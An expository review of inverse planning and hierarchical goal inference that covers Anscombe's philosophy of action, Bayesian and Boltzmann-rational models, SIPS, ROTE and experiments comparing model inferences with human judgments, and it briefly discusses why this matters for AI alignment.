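# Inferring hierarchical goals from low-level actions through inverse planning

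## Actions, goals and the levels between them

Inverse planning is a way of inferring a person's goals from their actions. The observer assumes that the person is taking sensible steps towards some goal, considers which goals would make those steps sensible, and gives those goals more credence. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and works out the actions that would reach it. Cognitive scientists use inverse planning to model how people understand one another, and computer scientists use it to build systems that recognise what a user is trying to do.

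Most of what people do has several levels, so the phrase "the goal" is ambiguous. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016) point out in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model* that even checking email involves moving the fingers and eyes, choosing between mouse and keyboard, and searching for the right app. Checking email usually serves a higher goal too, such as finding out whether the landlord has replied. Hierarchical inverse planning tries to recover all of these levels.

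### The man at the pump

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) imagined a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews and perhaps planning a world war. The poisoner hopes that good men will take power once the chiefs are dead, and has told the man at the pump all this. *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, reproduces the passage, in which muscles with Latin names are also contracting in the man's arm, the arm is casting a shadow that looks like a face from one spot, and the pump is clicking out a rhythm. What is the man doing?

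Anscombe sorts the candidate descriptions by asking the man "Why?" He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the household. Each answer gives the next level up. If someone asks why he is clicking out that rhythm, he answers that he didn't know he was, so Anscombe excludes that description. Each remaining description gives an intention in the action as the previous one describes it, and the last gives an intention of everything below it.

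Anscombe's series of "Why?" questions can extend to goals beyond what the agent is doing now. The man at the pump is not bringing about good government as he pumps, but he may be pumping for the sake of it. Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), adds that the series reverses the order in which the agent reasons. The agent starts from an end and works down to something he can do with his arm, while the questioner starts from the action and works back to the end. This is very nearly inverse planning, except that an observer has to guess the man's reasons instead of asking him for them.

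Anscombe asked whether the man performs four actions or one, and answered that he performs one action with four descriptions. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, traces a long dispute back to that question. "Unifiers" such as Donald Davidson agree with her, while "multipliers" such as Alvin Goldman count several actions. One of Goldman's arguments relies on the word "by". A man puts the light on by flipping a switch, but he does not flip the switch by putting the light on. Identity holds in both directions, so Goldman argues that these must be two acts.

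Someone inferring goals does not need to settle how many actions there are, because the levels have the same order on either view. But "by" can link an action to an effect that was not its goal. In an example of Davidson's, a man flips a switch, lights the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He alerts the prowler by flipping the switch, but he does not flip it in order to alert the prowler. An onlooker can see the effects, including side effects, and has to work out which of them the man intended.

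Knowing about an effect is not enough to make it a goal, either. Anscombe considers a second pumper, who knows about the poison but doesn't care and is only doing his job. He makes the same movements and the same people die, but poisoning them is not among his reasons. Anscombe holds that nobody can do one thing in order that another should happen while accepting that the other will not happen. This suggests a test to distinguish the two men. If they were told that the poison had lost its strength, the would-be killer would lose his reason to pump, while the man doing his job would carry on. Someone who only watches them pump on an ordinary day does not see how they would respond to that news.

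Unlike an observer, the man doesn't have to watch his own arm to find out what he is doing. He knows it by knowing how the parts of his action fit together, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list but margarine is in the basket, the shopper has made a mistake, whereas if the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the mistake is the detective's. Inverse planning would be harder for the detective than keeping a record, because he would have to infer the shopper's list from the basket while allowing for the chance that the margarine was a mistake.

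### Time, purpose and abstraction

Writers on action use the word "hierarchy" for at least three different orderings, which are easy to confuse. *Everyday robotic action* (de Kleijn, Kachergis and Hommel, 2014) gives the example of making tea, which involves boiling the water, putting a tea bag in the pot, pouring in the water, and pouring the tea into cups.

As it stands, that is an ordering of steps in time. Steps can contain smaller steps, so the ordering can also have levels. Brushing one's teeth includes putting toothpaste on the brush, which in turn includes taking the lid off the tube. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* gives the example of a person with one bad hand, who might take the lid off with their teeth and leave the rest of the routine unchanged.

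The "Why?" series at the pump orders means to ends, with each thing done for the sake of the one above it. *Limb apraxia and active inference in the visuomotor pathways* distinguishes bare movements, such as reaching, grasping and twisting, from actions such as hammering a nail, in which a string of movements is united by its intended outcome and not merely by the order in which they occur.

*Hierarchy of Idea-Guided Action and Perception-Guided Movement* reports a scheme from Grafton and Hamilton that orders four levels from concrete to abstract: the motion of the body, the commands to the muscles, the goal of the movement, and the intention that the movement serves.

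People treat the three orderings as the same because they agree in many examples. But they can differ, as when a woman makes tea on a cold afternoon because she wants a hot cup to hold.

Someone making tea boils the water before putting the bag in the pot, but she does not do the first in order to do the second. Both steps serve the tea, and she could do them in either order. She rinses the pot last, but she did not make the tea in order to rinse the pot. An observer who assumes that the last action in a sequence is its goal will therefore infer the wrong goal.

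Abstraction is a misleading guide to the order of means and ends in a different way. She makes tea to warm her hands, yet warming her hands is about as concrete as an aim can be. "Preparing a hot drink" is more abstract than "making tea", but it is a vaguer description of the same action, not a further end that making tea serves. The mismatch is worse at the bottom of the scale. Contracting a particular muscle is more concrete than lifting the kettle, but she has probably never heard of the muscle, so it is not part of her reasons.

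Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues, in *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control*, distinguish the breakdown of an action into subactions from the hierarchy that researchers postulate in the brain's control processes. De Kleijn and colleagues observe that many authors have concluded that the control of action must be hierarchical because people can describe actions that way, for example describing going on holiday as packing the bags, loading the car and driving to the city. The description alone does not justify that conclusion, since a correct account of what the woman's steps are for could be neutral about how her motor cortex produces them.

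Hierarchical inverse planning is meant to recover the means-end hierarchy, in which actions, subgoals and goals are ordered so that each serves the one above it.

### From goals to numbers

A goal here is a state of affairs that a person acts to bring about. A subgoal is a goal that the person pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The final goal is the one at the top of the plan under study, which the person does not pursue to reach any other goal in that plan.

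Which goal counts as final depends on the behavior under study. The death of the household is the final goal if we study only the morning's pumping, but a subgoal on the way to a better government if we study the whole conspiracy. Anscombe rejected the Aristotelian proof that a man's actions must have a final end, but she thought that one can only keep asking a person "What for?" until the answer shows what is desirable about the thing. She also thought that good things come in many kinds, so two chains of reasons in the same life need not stop at the same place.

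To compute with goals, researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. A state is a description of how things stand at a given moment. An action is something the agent can do there. A reward function gives a numerical account of what the agent wants by assigning a value to each state or action, and costs are negative rewards. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The name "Markov" marks a simplifying assumption, that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present action and not on how the agent got there. In symbols, the process consists of:

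- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. An ideal planner looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + ….

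Nakahashi and colleagues illustrate this with a small warehouse. The state is the worker's location, and the actions are moves up, left and right. Each move has a reward of −2. Reaching the right delivery point gives a reward of 100, but only once the worker has collected every item on the list. Moves always succeed, and the discount factor γ is 1, so delay does not in itself reduce the value of a reward. Delivering the order is the final goal, and fetching each item is a subgoal.

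A worker whose shortest route is ten moves long nets 100 − 20 = 80 if she has no detour to make. If the list includes an item that adds two moves, the longer route nets 100 − 24 = 76. That is now the best she can do, because the shorter route no longer earns the 100. The detour looks wasteful unless the observer knows the list as well as the destination.

Her location doesn't show what she has already picked up, so location alone cannot determine what she should do next. Nakahashi and colleagues therefore also track her current subgoal and make her choice of action depend on both.

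A goal is one of the simplest reward functions, giving a reward when the desired state is reached. Reward functions in general can express more, such as how much effort a goal is worth or how far the agent would trade it for another. But they don't show whether the agent wants one thing for the sake of another. Suppose a worker's reward function assigns 10 points to picking up a box. We can't tell from that number alone whether the worker wants the box itself or only needs it for a delivery.

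The step from actions back to goals uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

The probability of a goal after seeing the actions depends on how likely those actions are under the planner's policy for that goal, and on how plausible the goal was beforehand.

### Why the level matters for AI alignment

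AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Chen, Tielman and colleagues write in *AI Alignment Dialogues* (2023) that most current approaches try to learn what people value from data on their behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building systems that learn human values, and one method for doing this is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. If a machine is to take its goals from what people do, the level at which it interprets their actions matters a great deal.

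*The Take Control Course*, a paper on group therapy, describes a hierarchy of goals in which a person wants to be successful, so she tries to meet her deadlines, and to meet them she stays late to work on an important project. An assistant that correctly sees that she is staying late, but not why, might help with the wrong thing by ordering dinner to her desk and clearing her evenings. One that understands she is trying to meet a deadline might take over some of the work so that she can go home.

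Some difficulties remain at the higher levels. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who points out that people differ in what they value and do not always act rationally, which makes their values hard to infer from their behaviour. Chen and colleagues add a concern from their own work on software that helps people change their habits. Behavioural data record what a user has done so far, so they may contain little or no trace of an aspiration, which is an aim for her own future conduct that does not yet govern what she does.

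## How inverse planning infers a goal from actions

Inverse planning gets P(actions | goal), the likelihood in Bayes' rule, from a model of how people plan. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) bases the method on a principle of rationality from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: people tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given what they believe.

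### The calculation

The observer starts with a list of goals that the person might have. For each goal, she works out what a planner with that goal would do in each situation the person passed through. She scores the person's actual moves by how probable they would be for that planner, and multiplies the score by the prior, which is how plausible the goal was before the person moved. Dividing by the total for all the goals makes the results add up to 1. For a goal g, and an action aₜ taken in state sₜ at each step t:

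P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and ∏ₜ means the product of the terms for all the steps. Multiplying the terms assumes that the choices are independent of one another once the goal and the state are fixed.

The probability of a single action usually has this form:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for goal g. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, Q is minus the number of steps in the rest of the trip. The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions available in that state, so that their probabilities add up to 1. An agent that chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational, which means it takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones.

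The parameter β sets how much more often a person in the model chooses a better action over a worse one. Suppose a walker comes to a corner where one turn makes her trip two steps longer than the other. If β is 0, she is equally likely to take either. If β is 1, the odds of her taking the shorter way are e² to 1, a probability of about 88%, and if β is 3, the probability is about 99.8%. Baker and colleagues point out that a high β closely fits people who take the shortest path but poorly fits people who wander, while a low β fits nearly everyone moderately well but no one closely.

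### A walk to the library

A woman walks to the library past a pharmacy. Her path is four steps longer than the direct route, because she takes two steps off it and two steps back. An observer considers two goals, "library" with a prior of 0.9 and "pharmacy, then library" with a prior of 0.1. Each step reduces utility by 1, and β is 1.

If she only wants the library, each of the two steps towards the pharmacy makes the rest of her trip two steps longer than the best step would have. Each one therefore multiplies the likelihood by e⁻². The steps back carry no further penalty, because from where she is now they are the quickest way to the library. The detour as a whole contributes a factor of e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. If she wants to visit the pharmacy first, none of her steps is wasted and the factor is 1. The exact calculation would also divide by the sum over the available actions at each step.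 Treating those normalising constants as equal for the two goals gives:

P("pharmacy, then library" | path) = 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.018) ≈ 0.86

The observer can infer the woman's goal before she reaches the library. The probability is 0.45 after one step towards the pharmacy and 0.86 after the second.

Now put the pharmacy on the shortest path to the library. Her steps are equally efficient for both goals, the likelihoods are equal, and the posterior stays at 0.1. She may well be going to the pharmacy, but her route gives the observer no reason to think so. (If there were several equally short paths, choosing the one past the pharmacy would be mild evidence, because the normalising constants would differ.)

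So the path is evidence for the errand because it is an inefficient way to the library. Work on goal recognition with planning software often describes the same evidence in terms of the goal that the actions do fit. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) describes a cost-based approach in which actions that fit a near-optimal plan for a goal count as evidence for that goal. The walk past the pharmacy fits a near-optimal plan for the errand, but this helps the observer only because the walk does not fit a near-optimal plan for going only to the library.

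People seem to reason this way too. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. In two conditions, the alien took the same path around a wall. When the wall was solid, viewers thought goals A and B were about equally likely until the alien had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap, they rated B much less likely early on, since an alien heading for B could have gone straight through.

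How much a detour counts as evidence depends on β. The posterior for the pharmacy is 0.45 with β at 0.5 and above 0.99 with β at 2. The observer must also consider other reasons for an indirect path. Baker and colleagues imagine a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, have changed her mind, or have just finished an errand. A model with one fixed goal can only treat her turn as noise. In the alien experiment, the model that best matched viewers' judgments allowed the goal to change along the way. Baker and colleagues also tested a model with subgoals.

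The woman on her way to the library could also be wrong about the world. If she believes the direct road is closed, her detour isn't wasteful from her point of view. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) handles such cases by computing the value of each action from the state the agent believes it is in, and inferring the agent's beliefs together with its goal.

### A goal or a reward function

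Baker and colleagues treat "inverse planning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as nearly the same thing, and both use Bayes' rule in the same way. They usually differ in what the observer assigns probabilities to. In the library example, the observer assigns them to a short list of goals. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions into a probability distribution over reward functions.

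There are far too many reward functions to list. Even in a world with only 125 states, a reward function that gives each state a value consists of 125 numbers, each of which could take any value. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sampled them with a random search that visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) reports their finding that the average of the posterior distribution is a good estimate to act on, because planning with it minimises the expected loss from having the wrong reward function.

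A reward function could show, for example, that the walker will go two steps out of her way for a shady street but not five. This is useful for building a machine that does the task as the expert would want it done, even in new situations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has that aim and still uses the Boltzmann formula. However, reward functions are flexible enough that many different ones can explain the same behaviour.

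Since a goal is a simple reward function, inferring which goal on a list a person has is a special case of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) whose prior excludes every reward function not on the list. But inverse planning can be broader than IRL. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes it as inferring features of how a person thinks, such as biases in what they attend to, which reward learning alone generally can't recover. Another such feature is how far ahead the person plans.

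### Plans that fail

The Boltzmann formula allows for only one kind of mistake, in which an agent knows the value of every action but occasionally takes a worse one. People also make mistakes because they didn't think far enough ahead, such as forgetting their keys and locking themselves out.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested how observers deal with an agent's planning mistakes. In their maze, an agent wants one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one animation, the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the other two keys, and gets stuck at the second door.

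People watching recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they knew it could no longer reach the gem. In the Boltzmann model, however, the probability for red fell at that moment and the probability for yellow rose, because yellow was now the only gem within reach without a key. The model assumes that the agent has worked out the value of every action, and such an agent would hardly ever open that door if it wanted the red gem. The model therefore treats a failed attempt to get the gem as evidence that the agent didn't want it.

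Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, had already proposed a way round this problem, on which Alanqary and colleagues built. Their model assumes an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again. When its plan runs out, or it finds itself somewhere the plan didn't anticipate, the agent draws a random search budget, which limits how many states it will examine. It then searches for a way forward, picking the next state s to examine with probability proportional to

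exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

where f(s, g) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the distance from there to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the agent carries out whatever partial plan it has found. The formula looks like the Boltzmann one, but the randomness is now in what the agent considers and no longer in what it does. If the rough estimate of distance ignores doors, a gem behind two doors looks close, and spending the key on the first door looks like progress.

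To infer the goal of such an agent, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It keeps a collection of guesses, known as particles, each of which consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw the goals of the particles from the prior.
2. After each observation, extend a particle's plan if it doesn't reach that far yet, by running the planner from where the agent would be.
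3. Multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the observation under its plan.
4. If a few particles come to hold most of the weight, copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones. Then try out some changes, such as a different goal close to where the agent is now, or a new plan from about the point where the guessed path and the real one parted.

The probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles with that goal divided by the total weight of all particles. The algorithm plans only as far ahead as it needs to, whereas standard Bayesian IRL must compute a complete policy for every goal before it can interpret the first action.

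In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths, SIPS's inferences correlated with people's average judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. One of the paths shows why. The agent picks up a key, sets off, and then turns back for a second key it needs to reach the blue gem. People and SIPS both switched to blue at that point. Bayesian IRL kept favouring yellow because it assumes the agent makes random slips and so is fairly likely to undo its own moves.

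Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared the methods on four tasks: the gem maze, a taxi delivering a passenger, an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and an intruder planning attacks on computer servers. They used two versions of Bayesian IRL, one of which, the "oracle", was given in advance the states the agent would visit and concentrated its computation on them. The oracle is therefore a benchmark and could not be used in practice. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first, after a quarter of the path and after three quarters.

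| Task | Number of goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.53, then 0.67 | 0.33, then 0.92 | 0.42, then 0.86 |
| Gem maze | 3 | 0.74, then 0.74 | 0.33, then 0.33 | 0.44, then 0.80 |
| Lettered blocks | 5 | 0.78, then 0.91 | 0.42, then 0.56 | 0.73, then 0.96 |
| Server attacks | 20 | 0.65, then 0.87 | 0.05, then 0.05 | 0.94, then 1.00 |

SIPS easily beat ordinary Bayesian IRL on the three larger tasks, but mostly for computational reasons. In the gem maze and the server task, Bayesian IRL scored no better than guessing because its planning had not converged. In the small taxi world, where its planning did converge, Bayesian IRL was ahead of SIPS by the end. The oracle version was ahead late in the path on all four tasks, but SIPS did better early on in three of them and was usually more confident in the right answer. With the lettered blocks,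 for example, SIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.90 after three quarters of the path, compared with 0.45 for the oracle.

These tests also favored SIPS, because the inefficient paths came from the same kind of agent that it assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore tried it on five human players. After three quarters of the path, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% with the blocks. When the block-stacking agent used a much cruder estimate of distance than SIPS assumed, the figure fell to 43%. A 2026 paper, *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, uses SIPS to infer what another agent wants and believes.

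Alanqary and colleagues extended the model to two further kinds of mistake. The agent may carry out the wrong action by accident, or it may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. In one animation, an agent that wants to spell "pear" stacks the blocks as "paer" and later corrects itself. People identified "pear" as soon as the four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann model rated words like "reap" as more likely, since "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

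Overall, the extended model's inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.87 in the maze task and 0.86 in the block task, better than any of the alternatives. But the Boltzmann model did slightly better when the only mistakes were accidental actions in the maze. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, probably because the agent only had to undo one or two moves, which looks much like an accidental action. The Boltzmann model seems to be good enough for small errors but to go wrong when a person's plan or idea of the goal is mistaken.

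Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this matters for AI systems meant to help people, which should not treat a person's failure to achieve a goal as evidence that they never wanted it. SIPS partly avoids this mistake, but only for goals on a fixed list, all of which it treats as final goals.

### Behaviour as scripts

Inverse planning assumes that even an agent that plans badly is pursuing a goal. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that many everyday interactions are simpler than this and follow scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing can predict the person's next action without knowing their destination.

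The ROTE method prompts a large language model to write short Python programs that would produce the behaviour observed so far, then weights the programs using Bayes' rule. A program's prior is the probability the language model assigned to its text. The likelihood assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action the program predicts and divides the remaining ε among the other actions. ROTE predicts the next action by a weighted vote of the programs.

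This is the library calculation with programs in place of goals, but it doesn't use Q, so inefficiency no longer counts against a hypothesis. A program that walks back and forth between two walls forever is a good explanation of someone who does that, even if the walking has no purpose.

Habit would change the answer in the library example too. The observer might add a third possibility, that the woman is only going to the library but always takes this route out of habit. If this possibility has a prior of 0.1, leaving 0.8 for an ordinary trip to the library, and predicts her path as well as the errand does, the probability of the errand falls from 0.86 to about 0.47. The detour is still evidence against an ordinary trip, but it doesn't help the observer tell an errand from a habit.

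Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with coloured blocks, where agents followed ten hand-written scripts. Some patrolled the walls, and others fetched and moved blocks. Ten people also acted out the scripts. ROTE predicted actions about ten steps ahead correctly 52% of the time for the scripted agents and 33% for the human players. Asking a language model for the next action directly gave 34% and 18%. In a household simulator, where the agents did chores such as tidying up toys, ROTE predicted the next type of action correctly 54% of the time, against 33% for direct prompting.

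After watching an agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE could also predict its behaviour in a different grid without writing new programs. It was less accurate there than in the original grid, but still more accurate than the other methods.

These results are good evidence that programs can predict routine behaviour, but weaker evidence against inverse planning. The programs were compared with AutoToM, a system by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) in which a language model proposes hypotheses about an agent's goals and beliefs and inverse planning tests them. AutoToM scored zero with two of the three small language models that Jha and colleagues tried. With the third, it scored 20% for scripted agents and 16% for human players. Choosing at random among the six possible actions would score about 17%. A baseline that does no better than chance can't show much about the approach it represents.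 The human players followed scripts because they were asked to, so the study also doesn't show how much of ordinary life is scripted.

The details also suggest that goals still matter. In a separate study, 25 people tried to predict the human players' actions, and ROTE did about as well overall. It was better than people at predicting simple repetitive patterns, such as moving up until blocked and then down, but people were much better when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. When Jha and colleagues forced ROTE's programs into a rigid script format, its predictions in the household simulator got much worse. They suggest that traditional inverse planning may be better suited to such cases.

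Research on household robots has a similar division. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes one family of methods that infers a person's current goal but ignores their habits, so a robot using these methods can't predict from the time of day that someone will want coffee at eight. Another family predicts actions from the person's history without inferring goals. A robot using the second family could have the coffee ready on time, but if there were none left, it would need the person's reason for wanting coffee to determine whether tea would do instead.

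## Telling a subgoal from a final goal

A mistake, an errand or a change of mind could each explain a single indirect path, like that of the woman who turns and runs back down the street, but these explanations lead to different expectations about her next trip. If she made a mistake, she will probably go straight next time. If she has a regular errand, she will make the same detour again. If she changed her mind, this route doesn't help much in predicting her next one.

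### Three models of an indirect path

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, turned each explanation into a model that an observer could use. All the models assume a Boltzmann-rational planner, so the agent can always take a worse step by chance. They differ in the goals the agent can have.

In the single-goal model, the agent picks one place and heads there until it arrives, so large detours fit the model only if β is low.

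In the subgoal model, the agent picks a complex goal with probability κ, which is a final place and one point that the agent must pass through on the way. With probability 1 − κ, the agent picks only a final place. The observer calculates the probability of a final place by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that end there.

In the changing-goal model, the agent has one goal at a time but may switch after any step. If there are k possible goals, then:

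P(gₜ₊₁ = i | gₜ = j) = 1 − γ if i = j, and γ / (k − 1) otherwise

The observer starts from her beliefs about the agent's goal at the previous step, allows for the probability γ that the agent has since switched goals, and then reweights each goal by how well it explains the latest move. Older evidence therefore gradually counts for less. With three goals and γ at 2/3, the agent is in effect drawing a new goal at random at every step, so its past moves carry no information about its current goal. The model reduces to the single-goal model when γ is 0, as does the subgoal model when κ is 0.

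A model with subgoals could explain too much, because an observer can fit any path as closely as she likes by placing subgoals all along it, as Baker and colleagues noted in 2009. Bayes' rule limits this because the observer has to divide the prior probability of complex goals among all those the agent might have.

Suppose the agent is on a grid of 17 by 8 squares, κ is 0.6, and any of the 136 squares could be the subgoal. The prior probability of each square is 0.6/136, or about 0.0044, compared with 0.4 for no subgoal, so the odds are about 91 to 1 against any particular square. If β is 5, each step costs 1, and the agent passes through the square on a path one step longer than necessary, the odds in favour of the subgoal are multiplied by roughly e⁵, or 148, which brings them to about 1.6 to 1. A path two steps longer than necessary gives a factor of about 22,000, which leaves little doubt.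 But if β is 1, the same two-step detour gives a factor of only about 7, and the observer should attribute it to a slip.

### Which explanation people choose

Baker and colleagues compared the models with people's judgments in three experiments. They also tested the rule of thumb that an agent wants whatever its latest move took it towards, regardless of its earlier moves.

In the first experiment, viewers watched aliens move through a maze and rated the three marked goals each time the animation paused. The models made similar predictions for most of the 99 animations. In one of the exceptions, an alien walked around a wall, ignoring a gap in it, and then turned towards goal B. Viewers favoured goal A until the alien turned, then immediately switched to B, as did the changing-goal model. The subgoal model shifted only weakly, and the single-goal model still favoured A because it gave the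 earlier moves as much weight as the latest one.

The rule of thumb also switched to B, and across the whole experiment it did almost as well as the changing-goal model. It went wrong when the latest move fitted both A and B. It then rated the two goals about equally, while viewers still preferred A if the alien had ignored the gap.

In the second experiment, another 16 people first saw the alien's whole path. Baker and colleagues then marked an earlier point on it and asked which goal the alien "had in mind" there. People gave different answers for different points on the same path. The single-goal and subgoal models assume that the final goal stays the same throughout, so they could not give different answers, and both did badly. But the question did not suit these models, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it may have encouraged people to think in terms of changing goals.

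The third experiment was designed to prompt people to infer subgoals. Its 23 participants watched an alien travel to a single marked goal. They then saw two paths the alien might take from a new starting place, one direct and one passing through a suspected subgoal, and rated on a nine-point scale which was more likely. They did this four times for each alien, seeing one more example path each time.

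When the alien repeatedly detoured through the same square, people expected it to do so from a new starting place too, and they grew more confident with each example. They were also more confident if the square was far off the direct route. If all the paths crossed the same square only because a wall was in the way, people did not infer a subgoal.

The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgments.

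| Task | Single goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge the goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict the next path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The 2007 paper covers only the first two tasks and ranks the three models in the same order. Its version of the subgoal model did better at judging earlier points, with a correlation of up to 0.78, but the changing-goal model still reached 0.95.

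The reversal in the last row makes sense. The single-goal model always predicts that the alien will go straight to its goal, and seeing detours doesn't change that prediction. The changing-goal model treats each detour as a change of goal, so it predicts more changes but not where they will happen. Under this model, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the alien to change goals at the same square on four separate trips. The subgoal model accounts for the repeated detours by assuming that the alien wants to pass through that square every time.

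This leaves open why people would think in terms of changing goals in one experiment and subgoals in another. Baker and colleagues suggest that viewers also infer which kind of goal they are dealing with, using everything they have seen the aliens do. To test this, they calculated how probable each model made the whole set of paths in an experiment. In all three experiments, the model that made the paths most probable also best matched people's judgments. In the third experiment, the subgoal model's log probability was about 58 higher than the changing-goal model's, while in the first, the changing-goal model's was only about 10 higher. These results fit their suggestion, although three experiments with similar mazes are a small test of it.

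### Several lists of subgoals

The subgoal model allows for only one stop, and in the third experiment it was the same stop on every trip. Real errands vary more. A man might stop at the market on his way home on some days and at the post office and the bakery on others, but never at all three on one trip. To understand his trips, an observer has to work out both how many different lists of errands he has and what is on each one.

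Nakahashi and colleagues built a model for this problem and tested it in their simulated warehouse. The warehouse has three delivery points and nine items in three rows of three. A worker can deliver at most one item from each row, so there are 63 possible lists of one, two or three items. Each job has one destination and one or more item lists, and a scheduler chooses one of those lists for each delivery. Workers also pick up items that are not on their lists, but only if this adds no steps to the route.

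The model scores a list by cutting the path into segments. The first segment runs from the start to the first item on the list, the next runs from there to the second item, and so on until the destination. The model then judges each move by the place that the worker should have been heading for at the time:

P(path | g₁, …, g_M) = ∏ₘ ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, gₘ)

Here g₁, g₂ and so on are the items in order, followed by the destination. For each gₘ, the second product covers the moves in that segment. A path that misses an item or reaches the items in the wrong order has zero probability under that list.

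Suppose a worker goes right to fetch item 5 and then comes back left to deliver it. Her first moves go the wrong way if the delivery point is her only goal, but if item 5 is a subgoal, she takes the quickest route to it and then the quickest route to the delivery point. In this model, each move has a penalty of 2 and β is 6, so a step that makes the rest of the trip two moves longer is e²⁴ times less probable than the best step. Even one small detour is therefore nearly conclusive evidence of a subgoal.

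To deal with the unknown number of lists, Nakahashi and colleagues use a Dirichlet process, which is a prior that sets no upper limit on the number of groups in the data. It assigns paths to lists one at a time. If N is the total number of paths and list k already accounts for nₖ of the others, the probability that a path also belongs to list k is proportional to

nₖ / (N − 1 + α) × P(path | list k)

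and the probability that it comes from a new list is proportional to

α / (N − 1 + α) × the average of P(path | list) over all possible lists

A list that already explains many paths is therefore more likely to be assigned the next one, and a small α makes new lists rare. Nakahashi and colleagues set α at 0.015. If one list accounts for seven of eight paths, a new list has to explain the remaining path about 470 times better on average (7/0.015) to be equally likely. It can easily do so if the path goes nowhere near the items on the old list. The observer can add lists as more paths come in, so the number doesn't have to be decided in advance.

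There are too many ways of grouping the paths to check them all, so the model searches at random. It starts by giving each path its own list. In each round, it reassigns the paths one by one using the probabilities above, then redraws each group's list with probability proportional to how well the list explains all the group's paths. After 5,000 rounds, the share of rounds in which a list appears estimates the probability that the job includes it.

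Nakahashi and colleagues recruited 29 adults in the United States to do the same task. After some training, the participants worked through 22 jobs. For each job, they saw eight paths and had to say how many item lists it had and which items were on each list. The researchers compared the share of people who chose each list with the probability the model assigned to that list.

The correlation was 0.973. They also tried three simpler methods:

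- The Independent model interprets each path separately, using the same formula for the likelihood. Its correlation with people's choices was 0.644.
- The Copy model assumes that every item on a path was on the worker's list, and scored 0.495.
- The Logical possibility model counts how many of the paths contain a given list, and scored 0.267.

One job had a single list containing only item 5. Every path made a detour to item 5 but also passed some other item, so no single path was enough to establish that item 5 was the only one on the list. People and the full model chose the list [5]. The simpler methods produced more lists than the job had because they could not discount items that appeared on only some paths.

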